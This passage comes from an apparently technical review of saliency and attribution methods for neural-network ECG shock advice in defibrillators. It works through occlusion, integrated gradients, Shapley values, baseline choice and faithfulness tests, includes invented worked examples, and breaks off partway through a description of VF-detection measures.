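Occlusion is the deletion test from the previous section, repeated along the strip. The researcher replaces a stretch R, runs the network again and records the drop in the score:

- Oᴿ = s(v) − s(vᴿ)

Here vᴿ is the trace with stretch R replaced. Hicks and colleagues trained a network to identify a patient's sex from an averaged heartbeat, then blanked one wave at a time. The network was 88.8% accurate with the whole beat, 87.5% without the P wave, 79.8% without the T wave and 62.4% without the QRS complex.

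Integrated gradients need a baseline, v′, an input that stands for "feature absent". The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the patient's trace and adds up the gradients on the way. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, derive the formula in three steps:

1. A point on the line is v′ + a(v − v′), where a runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient's trace.
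2. As a increases, voltage i changes at the constant rate vᵢ − v′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the score changes at the rate Σᵢ (vᵢ − v′ᵢ) × ∂s/∂vᵢ.
3. Integrating this rate from a = 0 to a = 1 gives the total change in the score, s(v) − s(v′). The part of the integral that belongs to sample i is its attribution.

As a formula, with the derivative taken at each point on the line:

- IGᵢ = (vᵢ − v′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂s/∂vᵢ) da

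The attributions add up to s(v) − s(v′), a property called completeness. Suppose a score equals a wave's height in microvolts, up to a maximum of 200. For a wave of 300 µV, the ordinary gradient is zero because a slightly taller wave would get the same score. On the line from 0 to 300 µV, the slope is 1 for the first two-thirds and 0 after that. The integrated gradient is therefore 300 × 2/3 = 200, which is the whole score.

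Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are stretches of the trace. Let n be the number of stretches and S any group of them that leaves out stretch i. Let u(S) be the score when the stretches in S keep their real voltages and a baseline replaces the rest. The Shapley value of stretch i is:

- φᵢ = Σ over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ u(S with i added) − u(S) ]

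|S| is the number of stretches in the group. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the stretches in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average rise in the score when someone restores stretch i, taken over every order in which they could restore the stretches. Shapley values also add up to the difference between the score of the full trace and the score of the baseline.

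Calculating exact Shapley values takes 1,024 runs of the network if the trace is divided into ten stretches. Treating each of the 625 samples separately would take about 10¹⁸⁸ runs, so researchers have to estimate the values. *RT-AFNet*, a study of atrial fibrillation, uses gradients to estimate a value for each time step. Positive values count towards atrial fibrillation and negative values count against it.

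### One invented detector

As a made-up example, a detector divides a strip of VF into ten stretches and applies the same filter to each, producing one response per stretch. Its score is s = 2m − 4, where m is the largest response. Stretch A has a response of 3.1, stretch B has 3.0 and the other eight have 0.5 each. The score is therefore 2.2 and the probability of "shockable" is 0.90.

Masking a stretch lowers its response to 0.5. With A masked, B has the largest response, so the score falls to 2.0 and the probability to 0.88. Masking B alone changes neither the score nor the probability. With both masked, the score is −3 and the probability is 0.05.

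| Attribution of the score | A | B | Each other stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Occlusion, one stretch at a time | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0 |

The gradient of the score with respect to each response is 2 for A and zero for the others, because only the largest response enters the score. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over the ten stretches and multiplies every response by the result, 0.2. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline where all ten responses are 0.5. As the responses move from this baseline to their actual values, A stays larger than B, so the method attributes the score's entire rise from −3 to 2.2 to A.

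Each Shapley value is the average increase in the score over the two orders in which A and B can be restored. Restoring A raises the score by 5.2 if A comes first and by 0.2 if it comes after B, so A's value is 2.7. Restoring B raises the score by 5.0 if B comes first and by 0 if it comes after A, so B's value is 2.5.

Every row is correct by its own definition. A very slight change in response would change the score only for A, so only A has a gradient above zero. Occlusion shows almost no effect because the verdict doesn't depend on either stretch alone, as one would expect in a case close to overdetermination. A and B together raised the score by 5.2, and Shapley values divide that rise between them. A doctor might conclude from the gradient map alone that A caused the shock, or from the occlusion map alone that no peak mattered.

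Small amounts of noise can make this worse. If noise lowered the response of A from 3.1 to 2.9, the probability would fall only from 0.90 to 0.88, but integrated gradients would give 5.0 to B and nothing to A. The Shapley values would barely change, to 2.4 for A and 2.6 for B. Gradient-based estimates of Shapley values may be less stable. They typically average integrated gradients over several baselines, so with only one baseline they would give 5.2 to A and 0 to B for the original strip.

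Trained ECG networks also produce such disagreements. One network in the study by Hicks and colleagues measured the PR interval, the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. Its Grad-CAM maps also coloured the T wave, but blanking the T wave raised the average error only from 2.7 to 3.8 milliseconds, while blanking the P wave raised it to 33. *Signal or noise?* (van der Harst and van Es, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on networks that classify ECGs and found low correlation between the maps.

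### Why a flat baseline means asystole

Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values need something to replace the missing signal. Programmers have often used zero, which draws a flat line on an ECG. Getnet and colleagues reject this baseline because no state of the heart produces an all-zero recording.

The flat trace used as a baseline closely resembles asystole. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a set of AED recordings, the median standard deviation of the voltage was 0.0055 millivolts in asystole and 0.2446 in sinus rhythm, about 45 times as much. A shock network has learned from labelled examples that a nearly flat trace means "no shock", so although the baseline is supposed to represent an absence of evidence, it is strong evidence against a shock.

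Integrated gradients with a zero baseline scale a VF strip up from a flat line to its full amplitude. A 300 µV strip is below the AHA's limit for asystole in the first third of this path, counts as fine VF in the second third and becomes coarse VF only in the last. Much of the change in the score may come from crossing these limits. In that case the map mainly explains why the strip isn't asystole, whereas a doctor may want to know why it isn't an organised rhythm. The five-block network's training data also contained no fine VF, so the middle third of the path lies outside what it was trained on.

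The same baseline can hide the evidence in an organised rhythm. A flat line and a normal rhythm both lead to "no shock", so their scores may be similar. If they are, completeness means that the attributions add up to almost zero, even if the QRS complexes kept the network from advising a shock. The quiet intervals between the complexes get almost no attribution regardless of how the network uses them, because the voltage there is close to zero and so vᵢ − v′ᵢ is too.

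Grad-CAM avoids this last problem because it multiplies filter responses instead of voltages. In *Robust and Generalizable Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, the maps for atrial fibrillation coloured the place just before the QRS complex, where the P wave would normally be. The researchers took this to mean that the network had learned to detect the P wave's absence. But the small irregular waves of atrial fibrillation can appear in the same place, and the map would look the same if the network had responded to those.

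Some networks can't process a flat line without a special rule. Lim and colleagues divide each strip by its standard deviation before it enters the network, and supply the logarithm of the original standard deviation as a separate input. A perfectly flat strip has a standard deviation of zero, so neither calculation works. Partial masking causes a less obvious problem. Blanking half of a VF strip lowers the standard deviation by about 30%, and the rescaling then makes the waves in the other half, which was meant to stay unchanged, about 40% taller.

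The separate amplitude input also limits what a map can show. When Lim and colleagues retrained their networks without it, specificity for asystole fell from 89.3% to 63.5%, although the test included only nine patients with asystole. Amplitude was clearly important to the output, but a Grad-CAM map would not show it, because it describes the whole strip and bypasses the convolutional layers.

### Other baselines

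Each alternative to zero creates an unnatural trace of its own.

| Replacement | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|
| Straight line between the edges of the gap | removes the sudden steps but leaves a quiet stretch |
| Faint noise | resembles asystole |
| Noise as tall as the signal | can resemble VF |
| Heavy smoothing | widens a narrow QRS complex, so that it looks more like VT |
| Average of many strips | almost flat, because the waves cancel out |
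| A resting ECG | adds R waves from another recording |

Masking with zeros can create a sharp step that was never in the patient's trace, and a network can respond to it. For example, if a steady stretch at 5 suddenly drops to zero, the filter (−1, 2, −1) gives 5 at the edge, where it gave 0 before. Joining the edges of the masked stretch with a straight line avoids the step.

Lim and colleagues used faint noise as artificial asystole for about 4% of their training strips, so it can represent asystole too, even though it might seem more natural than a flat line. An average of unrelated VF strips can also resemble asystole because their waves don't line up. Averaging 100 strips with an amplitude of 300 µV leaves only about 30 µV, well inside the range of asystole.

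Getnet and colleagues propose a resting ECG as the baseline, since cardiologists judge an abnormal trace by comparing it with a normal one. They recorded 54 people during seven activities, such as standing and running, and trained a network to recognise the activity. Their baseline was an ECG taken while sitting, which they shifted by up to one heartbeat to match each strip as closely as possible.

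The P and T waves received the highest attributions and the QRS complexes the lowest. The researchers' explanation is that exercise changes the QRS complex least. The method also lowers the QRS attributions, because the alignment tends to put one tall R wave on top of another, which makes vᵢ − v′ᵢ small there.

This baseline is harder to use for shock advice. An AED has no earlier ECG of the patient, and VF has no heartbeats to align one with. If a researcher borrowed a normal ECG, vᵢ − v′ᵢ would often be largest where the borrowed trace has its R waves, so the colours on the VF strip could cluster at places unrelated to the patient. Halfway along the path, the network would receive VF at half height with half-height QRS complexes on top, a mixture that fibrillating ventricles can't produce. Averaging over many shifts of the borrowed ECG would spread the colours out, but the network would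 still receive these mixtures.

The most sensible baseline depends on the comparison the doctor has in mind. Zero is a reasonable baseline for explaining why a trace was classified as VF and not asystole, but a poor one for explaining why it was classified as VF and not a heartbeat. If the baseline isn't stated, the doctor has to guess which comparison the map shows.

### Grad-CAM on shock advice during compressions

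In *Artificial intelligence for predicting shockable rhythm during cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2024), Ahn, Jung and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network's shock advice and offered it as the explanation of the network's decisions. They used 1,889 strips with compression artefact from 172 patients at a Korean hospital. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.867, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen shockable strip higher than a randomly chosen non-shockable one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect network would get 1.

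*Comparison of Neural Network Structures for Identifying Shockable Rhythm During Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, gives more detail about this network. On 227 test strips, the network had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 61.0%. That works out to 48 wrong shock verdicts on the 123 non-shockable strips, or about a third of all its shock verdicts. A saliency map can accurately explain one of these verdicts without showing that it was wrong.

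The network takes 500 samples and has three main convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling. If each pooling step halves the length, the last convolutional layer has around 125 positions, or one every 0.04 seconds. A Grad-CAM map from that layer could be much sharper than one from the five-block network, though each position would still draw on more than 0.04 seconds of the ECG.

The main difficulty with compressions is that every voltage in the strip is the sum of a signal from the heart and an artefact. Lim and colleagues note that compressions at 100 to 120 per minute produce waves at about 1.7 to 2 per second, along with faster components that overlap with VF. A peak that a map highlights in such a strip may come from the heart, the rescuer's hands or both. Sharper maps don't solve this, because none of the methods above divides a single voltage between its sources.

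Lim and colleagues made artificial strips by adding compression artefact, recorded from patients in asystole, to clean ECGs. Because both parts are known, a researcher could remove the artefact and run the network again, or treat the two signals as the players in a Shapley calculation. The hospital strips don't allow this, because nobody recorded the heart's signal separately.

The way the hospital team collected its strips is another reason for caution. For shockable rhythms, the team took strips from before the pause in compressions and from after it, while staff prepared the defibrillator. For non-shockable rhythms, it used only strips from before the pause. If compressions differ between these periods, a network could learn to use the difference as a clue. There is no evidence that it did, but a map that highlighted the compression waves could reflect either this shortcut or an ordinary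 mistake.

The team also cut many of the shockable five-second strips one second apart, so neighbouring strips overlap by four seconds. The 969 shockable strips therefore provide much less evidence than 969 independent strips would.

Lee and colleagues tried to improve on the original network with more complex designs. Networks with five and seven convolutional layers had areas under the curve of 0.737 and 0.695. A version with an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each part of the strip, reached 0.776. They evaluated the designs on different test strips and didn't check whether the differences were statistically significant, so the ranking is uncertain.

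Lee and colleagues describe attention as an aid to interpretation, but they published only accuracy figures for it, not maps. Their second-best design, at 0.829, was a recurrent network, which processes the strip in time order and has no convolutional layers. Grad-CAM needs convolutional layers, as *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* notes in its review of explanation methods, so this design would require a different kind of map.

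Accuracy during compressions is low outside this hospital too. Eftestøl, Kaczyńska and colleagues, in *A Convolutional Neural Network Approach for Classifying Cardiac Arrest Rhythms*, trained networks to separate five rhythms in four-second strips from cardiac arrests. Balanced accuracy was 90% on clean strips and 62% on strips with compression artefact. Filtering out the artefact first raised the 62% to 71%. The map a doctor sees from such a network will often explain a wrong answer.

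### Grad-CAM on fast rhythms

In *Beyond black-box electrocardiogram analysis*, Pantelidis, Mystakidi and colleagues (2026) retrained an existing network to recognise VT and four other fast rhythms: atrial fibrillation, atrial flutter, sinus tachycardia and supraventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles). The task was diagnosis from 12-lead hospital ECGs, not shock advice. For each rhythm, they trained the network on roughly 1,000 recordings with the rhythm and an equal number without it, and they used a separate set for testing.

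Specificity was at least 88% for every rhythm. Sensitivity ranged from 54% for atrial flutter to 87% for supraventricular tachycardia. The researchers then applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and examined important errors by eye, using two of the twelve leads. In atrial flutter, the maps marked the flutter waves that a cardiologist would look for.

The errors are more relevant to a defibrillator. The network misclassified some broad, paced QRS complexes as VT. It was also sensitive to noise and sometimes responded to P waves that weren't there, so it overreported atrial flutter. Broad complexes are a feature of VT, so a map that highlights a paced complex may look reasonable to a cardiologist even though the diagnosis is wrong. The colour doesn't show whether the network responded to the complex's width, its slope or its distance from the next one. These differences matter for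 shock advice because a paced rhythm at 70 beats per minute and VT at 200 can both have broad complexes, but only the VT calls for a shock.

Pantelidis and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM shows where the network's attention lies but not the logic behind it. They add that the maps depend on the network's design and the layer the researcher chooses.

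## Whether the map is faithful to the model

A correctly computed saliency map can still mislead a doctor about how the network reached its advice. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to a clinician. *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness in nearly the same way, as the degree to which explanations reflect a model's true reasoning.

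Suppose a manufacturer collects its organised rhythms from a hospital monitor that adds a faint electrical hum, and its VF recordings from AEDs that don't. The network could learn to advise no shock whenever the hum is present, and the hum is clearest in the quiet stretches between beats. A faithful map would then colour those stretches, even though a cardiologist would find a map that coloured the QRS complexes more convincing. The faithful map would expose a dangerous fault, because the device could withhold a shock from a patient in VF who is near a source of hum.

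### What cardiology studies check

Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024), in *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*, examined 213 studies that applied explanation methods to heart data. Of these, 92 (43%) did not assess the quality of the explanations. Another 79 compared the explanations with earlier publications, 27 used a quantitative measure and 23 asked experts. Eight studies used two of these approaches, so they are counted twice.

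Comparing an explanation with earlier publications or expert opinion can only show that it is plausible. Some quantitative measures have the same limit because they score the overlap between a map and a doctor's annotations, so fewer than 27 studies tested faithfulness. Even the study of pulse recordings that Salih and colleagues recommend as an example to follow compared three explanation methods with experts' annotations, then checked whether the agreement correlated with the network's accuracy.

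Of the studies that checked their explanations at all, only one reported explanations that contradicted earlier findings. It applied Grad-CAM to ECGs from people with congenital long QT syndrome, an inherited condition that doctors usually recognise by a long interval between the start of the QRS complex and the end of the T wave. The maps highlighted the QRS complex instead. This could be a discovery about the disease, a fault in the network or a fault in the map, and comparing the maps with the literature isn't enough to determine which.

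Such near-unanimous agreement is suspicious, because the 12 attribution methods that Arends and colleagues compared in *Signal or noise?* often produced maps with little in common. Those maps can't all be right about what a network uses. If almost every published map still has support in the literature, that support must be easy to find. Salih and colleagues suspect that researchers tend to choose the publications that fit their maps.

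Approval from doctors has the same weakness. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a written report based on Shapley values "increases trust" in a network's prediction. The survey recorded their reactions, but they could not tell from a report whether it matched the network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Cardiovascular Imaging*, a review of 28 studies, goes further and treats clinically plausible explanations as an answer to whether clinicians can trust the output, but that standard would lead the cardiologist in the hum example to trust the wrong map.

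### Randomising the weights

One test of faithfulness is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, which erases what it learned from the labelled traces, and then compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

Arends and colleagues trained 90 networks to recognise nine ECG diagnoses, using a single typical beat from each recording. They ran the randomisation test on one network, which detected atrial fibrillation, randomising its layers one at a time from the output backwards. Most methods soon produced maps that did not resemble the originals. Three methods still produced maps with some resemblance even when the whole network was random: input gradients, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network) and SmoothGrad (which averages the input gradients over many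 slightly noisy copies of the trace).

This result counts against the three methods, though perhaps less than it first seems. Every input was one beat with its QRS complex in the same place, and even random filters tend to respond strongly to a steep deflection. The maps for the trained and random networks could therefore look similar even if each was faithful to its network. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way, and the map could still highlight the wrong wave.

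### Deleting the highlighted parts

If a map marks what the network uses, deleting the marked parts should quickly ruin the network's performance. Arends and colleagues replaced the most highlighted samples, 1% at a time, with values interpolated from neighbouring samples plus a little noise, until they had replaced 30% of the input. Before the deletions, the networks had an average area under the ROC curve above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

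| Method | Map after randomising every layer | Area under the curve after replacing 30% |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | keeps some resemblance | about 0.50 |
| Input gradients | keeps some resemblance | about 0.65 |
| Gradient times voltage | almost no resemblance | about 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | almost no resemblance | 0.92 |

SmoothGrad did best on deletion but was among the three methods that did badly on randomisation, while Grad-CAM did the reverse. An engineer who ran only one test could recommend either method, depending on which test it was.

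Deletion tests can also mislead. On a strip of VF with a dozen similar peaks, a faithful map might highlight all twelve, but deleting the first few would not change the shock advice because the remaining peaks are enough to produce it. The replacement values can also create a trace unlike anything in the training data, and the network may then fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the network on the altered traces. However, the retrained network can learn to use whatever cues remain, so the result is better evidence about the data than about the network inside the device.

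A less obvious problem is that the score depends on how confident the network was to begin with. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) trained two networks to flag heartbeats with a dangerously long QT interval from pictures of single beats. One network received plain traces, and the other received traces with the area under the QT interval coloured according to a clinical rule that combines the interval with the heart rate. The researchers then scored eight explanation methods on 125 at-risk beats from 17 people with epilepsy, measuring faithfulness by how far the predicted risk fell when they altered the highlighted regions.

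For occlusion, the median faithfulness score was 0.82 with colour and −0.63 without it, but the colour network had flagged 85 of the 125 beats and the plain network only 23. When a network already predicts a low risk, altering the trace can't lower the prediction much, whatever the map highlights. On the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, the colour network's advantage in faithfulness disappeared, and for three methods it reversed. A comparison of maps from two shock networks would likewise need to use strips on which both networks are about equally confident.

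### Repeating the map

A map is hard to rely on if a little noise changes it completely. Hutchinson and colleagues measured stability by recomputing each map after small changes to the picture. Colour made almost every method more stable. For input gradients, the median similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.70, where 1 means that the maps have the same pattern. Most of this gain persisted on the 20 beats that both networks got right, unlike the gain in faithfulness.

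The benefit may not carry over to shock advice, because ventricular fibrillation (VF) has no QT interval to colour. The coloured pictures also contained much of the answer, since the clinical rule behind the colours also defined which beats counted as at risk.

Grad-CAM had a stability of 0.999 in this study and a faithfulness of 0.003, so its maps were almost perfectly repeatable but had almost nothing to do with the predicted risk. A map can be stable without being faithful, since a program that always coloured the middle of the picture would also be perfectly stable. Hutchinson and colleagues blame the low faithfulness on the coarse last layer, whose few values the software has to stretch over a thin line.

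This matters for defibrillators because the Korean hospital team that published maps of shock advice during compressions used Grad-CAM, which did badly on deletion tests in both studies above. The Korean network has a finer last layer than many, so its maps may be better than these results suggest, but that would have to be tested separately.

Retraining the network is a stricter test of whether its maps are repeatable. Arends and colleagues trained each of their networks ten times from different random starting weights. Maps from the same method had an average correlation of only 0.52 across the retrained networks. The correlation was 0.82 for SmoothGrad and 0.29 for guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation.

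A low correlation between maps doesn't necessarily mean they are unfaithful, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different waves, and faithful maps should then differ. The difference would still be awkward for a doctor, since a software update could change the explanation of a stored case without changing the advice.

### Comparing methods

Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that a map is faithful to the model. Arends and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between two methods, but both average gradients over altered inputs, and methods that share most of their arithmetic will share most of their mistakes. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because methods can measure different things, as the invented detector with stretches A and B showed. The researchers treated the correlations as a measure of similarity, not correctness.

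*Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia Detection from Electrocardiograms* (Beck and John, 2025) compares four methods that all estimate Shapley values. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because large differences between the maps are harder to attribute to the methods estimating different things. The network classified single heartbeats into six types with 98.3% accuracy on its validation data.

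Two of the methods, which rerun the network on many altered beats, gave cluttered maps with abrupt changes of colour. The other two, one based on gradients and one on a related technique, DeepLIFT, gave smoother maps that often marked the waves a doctor would use. Both marked the pacemaker's spike on a paced beat, for example, but on an early beat from the ventricles they marked a trough that doctors don't use for the diagnosis. The maps also varied between beats of the same type, even when the network had classified those beats correctly.

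Beck and John considered the smoother maps better suited to the task because they are easier to interpret. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a display, but it doesn't establish which map is faithful to the network. A network can rely on a few scattered samples, in which case a cluttered map would be the faithful one. The clutter could equally be error from estimating Shapley values with too few runs. A deletion test on the same beats would help decide between these explanations.

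### Traces with a known answer

In all the tests so far, nobody knows what the right map would look like. A researcher can get around this by planting a cue, for example by adding a tiny spike to every shockable training strip and no others, then training a new network. If removing the spike from a test strip reverses the advice, the network relies on the spike and a faithful map should mark it. Passing this test would be limited evidence that the maps are faithful for VF, though, because the disorder of VF, unlike a spike, has no definite position.

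In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) came close to such a test with ordinary ECGs. They trained networks to measure the height of the P, R or T wave, using a public collection of 21,799 recordings. A network that measures P waves should depend mainly on P waves, so the largest attributions should lie there. Two network designs and three waves gave six tests of each attribution method.

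Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation all favoured the R peak even when the network was measuring a different wave. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network and divides it up at each layer. Integrated gradients may favour the R peak partly because its formula multiplies by the difference between the voltage and the baseline, which is usually greatest there. Wagner and colleagues conclude that only input gradients passed all six tests, but a figure caption in the same paper states that every method favoured the QRS complex.

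The right answer isn't completely certain either, because a network could use the R peak to find its place in the beat before measuring the P wave, as Wagner and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, if several popular methods tend to highlight the R peak whatever the task, a map that colours the QRS complex is poor evidence that a shock network used it. Unfortunately, this is also the map a cardiologist would be most inclined to accept for an organised rhythm.

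Zannini, Hammer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations*, controlled what a network had learned instead of planting a cue. They used two networks for detecting atrial fibrillation, one with a long receptive field and one with a short one. They first trained the long-field network to predict how much the intervals between R waves vary, and the short-field network to find P waves. (The opposite pairing gave less consistent maps.) They then trained both networks to detect atrial fibrillation with up to eight layers frozen, keeping those layers' weights from the first task fixed.

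The maps changed as expected. With few frozen layers, the long network's maps partly marked the P wave and the stretch before the next QRS complex. With more frozen layers, they concentrated on the R peak, whose relevance was 145% higher than in the original network. In the short network, the relevance of P waves rose by up to 128% in recordings without atrial fibrillation. This is some evidence that the maps reflect what a network has learned, although the researchers warn against treating relevance as direct evidence that the network uses a feature.

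However, Zannini and colleagues define better interpretability as a closer match between the map and clinically meaningful regions chosen in advance, which is a definition of plausibility. Freezing eight layers gave the most focused maps, but the long network's accuracy was 87.0% in that setting, compared with 95.2% with three frozen layers. A manufacturer that optimised a shock network for focused maps could likewise make the device's advice worse.

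### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what anyone can infer from certain attributions, even if a program computes them perfectly. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the change in the score from the baseline to the input.
- Linearity: if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each voltage, then the attribution of a voltage depends only on its own function.

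Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. Input gradients and Grad-CAM don't satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Suppose a doctor wants to know how the score would respond if one wave were somewhat taller or shorter. One hypothesis is that a taller wave raises the score, and the other is that it lowers it. The doctor has to choose between them using only the attributions. The theorem makes two assumptions:

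1. The height can vary over a range around the patient's value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the doctor is asking about.
2. The possible models include ones that behave in either way inside this range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, for any rule that turns attributions into a choice:

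- sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here specificity is the chance of choosing the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of choosing the second when it is true. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. No rule can guarantee that the two add up to more than 1, which is the total from tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5).

The proof constructs models that differ in the way the doctor cares about but get the same attribution. In a made-up example with a single wave, the patient's wave is 1.0 millivolts high, the baseline is zero, and the doctor asks about heights from 0.9 to 1.1 millivolts. Each model's score changes linearly between the values below.

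| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.9 | Score at 1.0 | Score at 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0 |

With only one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 1.0 minus the score at 0. The wave's attribution is therefore 1 in models A, B and C, but making the wave slightly taller raises the score in A, lowers it in B and doesn't change it in C. Models A and D respond identically to any height the doctor asked about, but the wave's attribution is 1 in A and 0 in D. The same problem can occur with a whole strip because, by linearity, adding the same functions of the other 624 voltages to each model doesn't change this wave's attribution.

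The baseline is a problem because the attribution depends on how the model behaves at zero, far from the patient's trace, while the doctor is asking how it behaves near that trace.

The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't mean that every map misleads. If a doctor knew that the score rose steadily with the wave's height, a positive attribution would support the right conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case for a simple family of curved models with one input, and found that the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time.

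The theorem doesn't cover replacing the wave entirely with the baseline, because the range then includes the baseline. Attributions can mislead in this case too. In the invented detector, integrated gradients assigned all the attribution to stretch A, but masking A barely changed the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images. They moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. They checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the change, and whether the attributions identified the features to which the output was most sensitive. Integrated gradients and Shapley values did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data,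 but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. None of the data were ECGs, but a strip of 625 voltages probably has more in common with an image than with a table of about ten columns, so the image results may be more relevant.

Input gradients still correctly show whether the score responds to a small enough change, and for a linear model all the methods recover the behaviour exactly. A tester can also always skip the attributions and run the model many times on altered inputs. For ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the features can shift the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing all 625 voltages at once is infeasible.

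A doctor usually has a narrower question, such as whether the advice would change if one QRS complex were half as tall. Running the network once on the altered ECG answers it. The answer applies only to that alteration, but no theorem rules out finding it this way.

### What attribution can still expose

Researchers who defend attribution mostly defend it for finding faults. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* argues that relevance scores can help show whether a network responds to physiology or to artefact and noise, but it also cites a review that covered 45 studies and found explanation methods for ECGs insufficiently validated. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining attribution maps across groups of patients to audit a network before anyone uses it. They leave open whether a single patient's map helps a doctor with that case. In *ECG-XPLAIM*,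 Pantelidis, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues (2025) report that Grad-CAM maps of their arrhythmia network highlighted patterns of potential misclassification, but they judged the maps by eye.

The long network of Zannini and colleagues is a better-supported case. When eight of its layers were frozen, its maps concentrated almost entirely on the R peaks, which suggested that it was judging recordings by rhythm alone. Its errors were consistent with this. It wrongly reported atrial fibrillation in 18.2% of the recordings without it, and the intervals between R waves were much more irregular in these false positives than in the recordings it classified correctly (a coefficient of variation of 0.506 against 0.229). Other conditions also make the heartbeat irregular, so the network was using irregularity as a shortcut.

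The map alone could not have established that the network uses the timing of the R waves, because a coloured R peak doesn't show whether it uses the wave's height, shape or timing. The evidence for timing came from the errors and from a separate analysis, in which variation in R-wave height did not predict how certain the network was at this setting. The researchers had also trained the network on rhythm first, so they had a good idea of what to look for.

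An engineer could use a map of shock advice in the same way. If the map colours the compression waves in one of the artificial strips that Lim and colleagues made, the engineer can remove the artefact and run the network again. If the advice changes, the network depends on the artefact in that strip, whether or not the map was faithful. A map with no suspicious colours does not show that the network ignores artefacts. In the hum example, the engineer would see only well-marked QRS complexes and would have no reason to test for the hum.

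## Explanations that name a property of the waveform

An explanation can name a property of the waveform, such as "the complexes are broad and come 200 times a minute", whereas a saliency map only highlights parts of the ECG. Naming a property suits VF because its disorder isn't confined to one part of the trace. Engineers worked out many such properties long before neural networks, since older algorithms needed measurements to compare with thresholds.

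### Three measures of fibrillation

Two invented patterns are enough to try the measures by hand. Each has 16 voltages, lasts half a second and then repeats.

- VF-like: 0, 7, 10, 7, 0, −6, −8, −6, 0, 4, 6, 4, 0, −6, −9, −6
- Beat-like: 0, 1, 0, 0, 10, −4, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

The first waveform rises and falls four times a second. Each beat of the second has a small P wave, a tall QRS complex, a low T wave and a flat stretch, and the rate is 120 beats per minute.

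The threshold crossing sample count is the share of samples that lie further from zero than a fifth of the greatest height:

- c = 100 × (number of samples with |vᵢ| > 0.2 × max|v|) / (number of samples)

The greatest height is 10 in both patterns, so the threshold is 2. In the VF-like pattern, 12 of the 16 samples (75%) exceed it, while in the beat-like pattern only the two QRS samples (12.5%) do. On a real trace, the algorithm first tapers the ends of each three-second stretch so that a partial complex at the edge has less effect, then averages the percentages from several overlapping stretches.

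Because the threshold moves with the tallest sample, faint noise in asystole can score as high as VF. Lim and colleagues show the same effect in their network's input, where asystole and VF look alike once each strip has been rescaled. A single artefact can also hide VF. If one sample in the VF-like pattern were a spike of 60, the threshold would rise to 12 and the count would fall from 75% to 6%.

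The second measure is VF-filter leakage, one of a dozen methods that Amann, Tratnig and Unterkofler (2005), in *Reliability of old and new ventricular fibrillation detection algorithms*, compared. It shifts the trace by half a wave and adds it to the original. In a smooth, regular wave every peak then meets a trough and they cancel. The leakage l is the share that remains:

- h = π × Σ|vᵢ| / Σ|vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁|, rounded to a whole number
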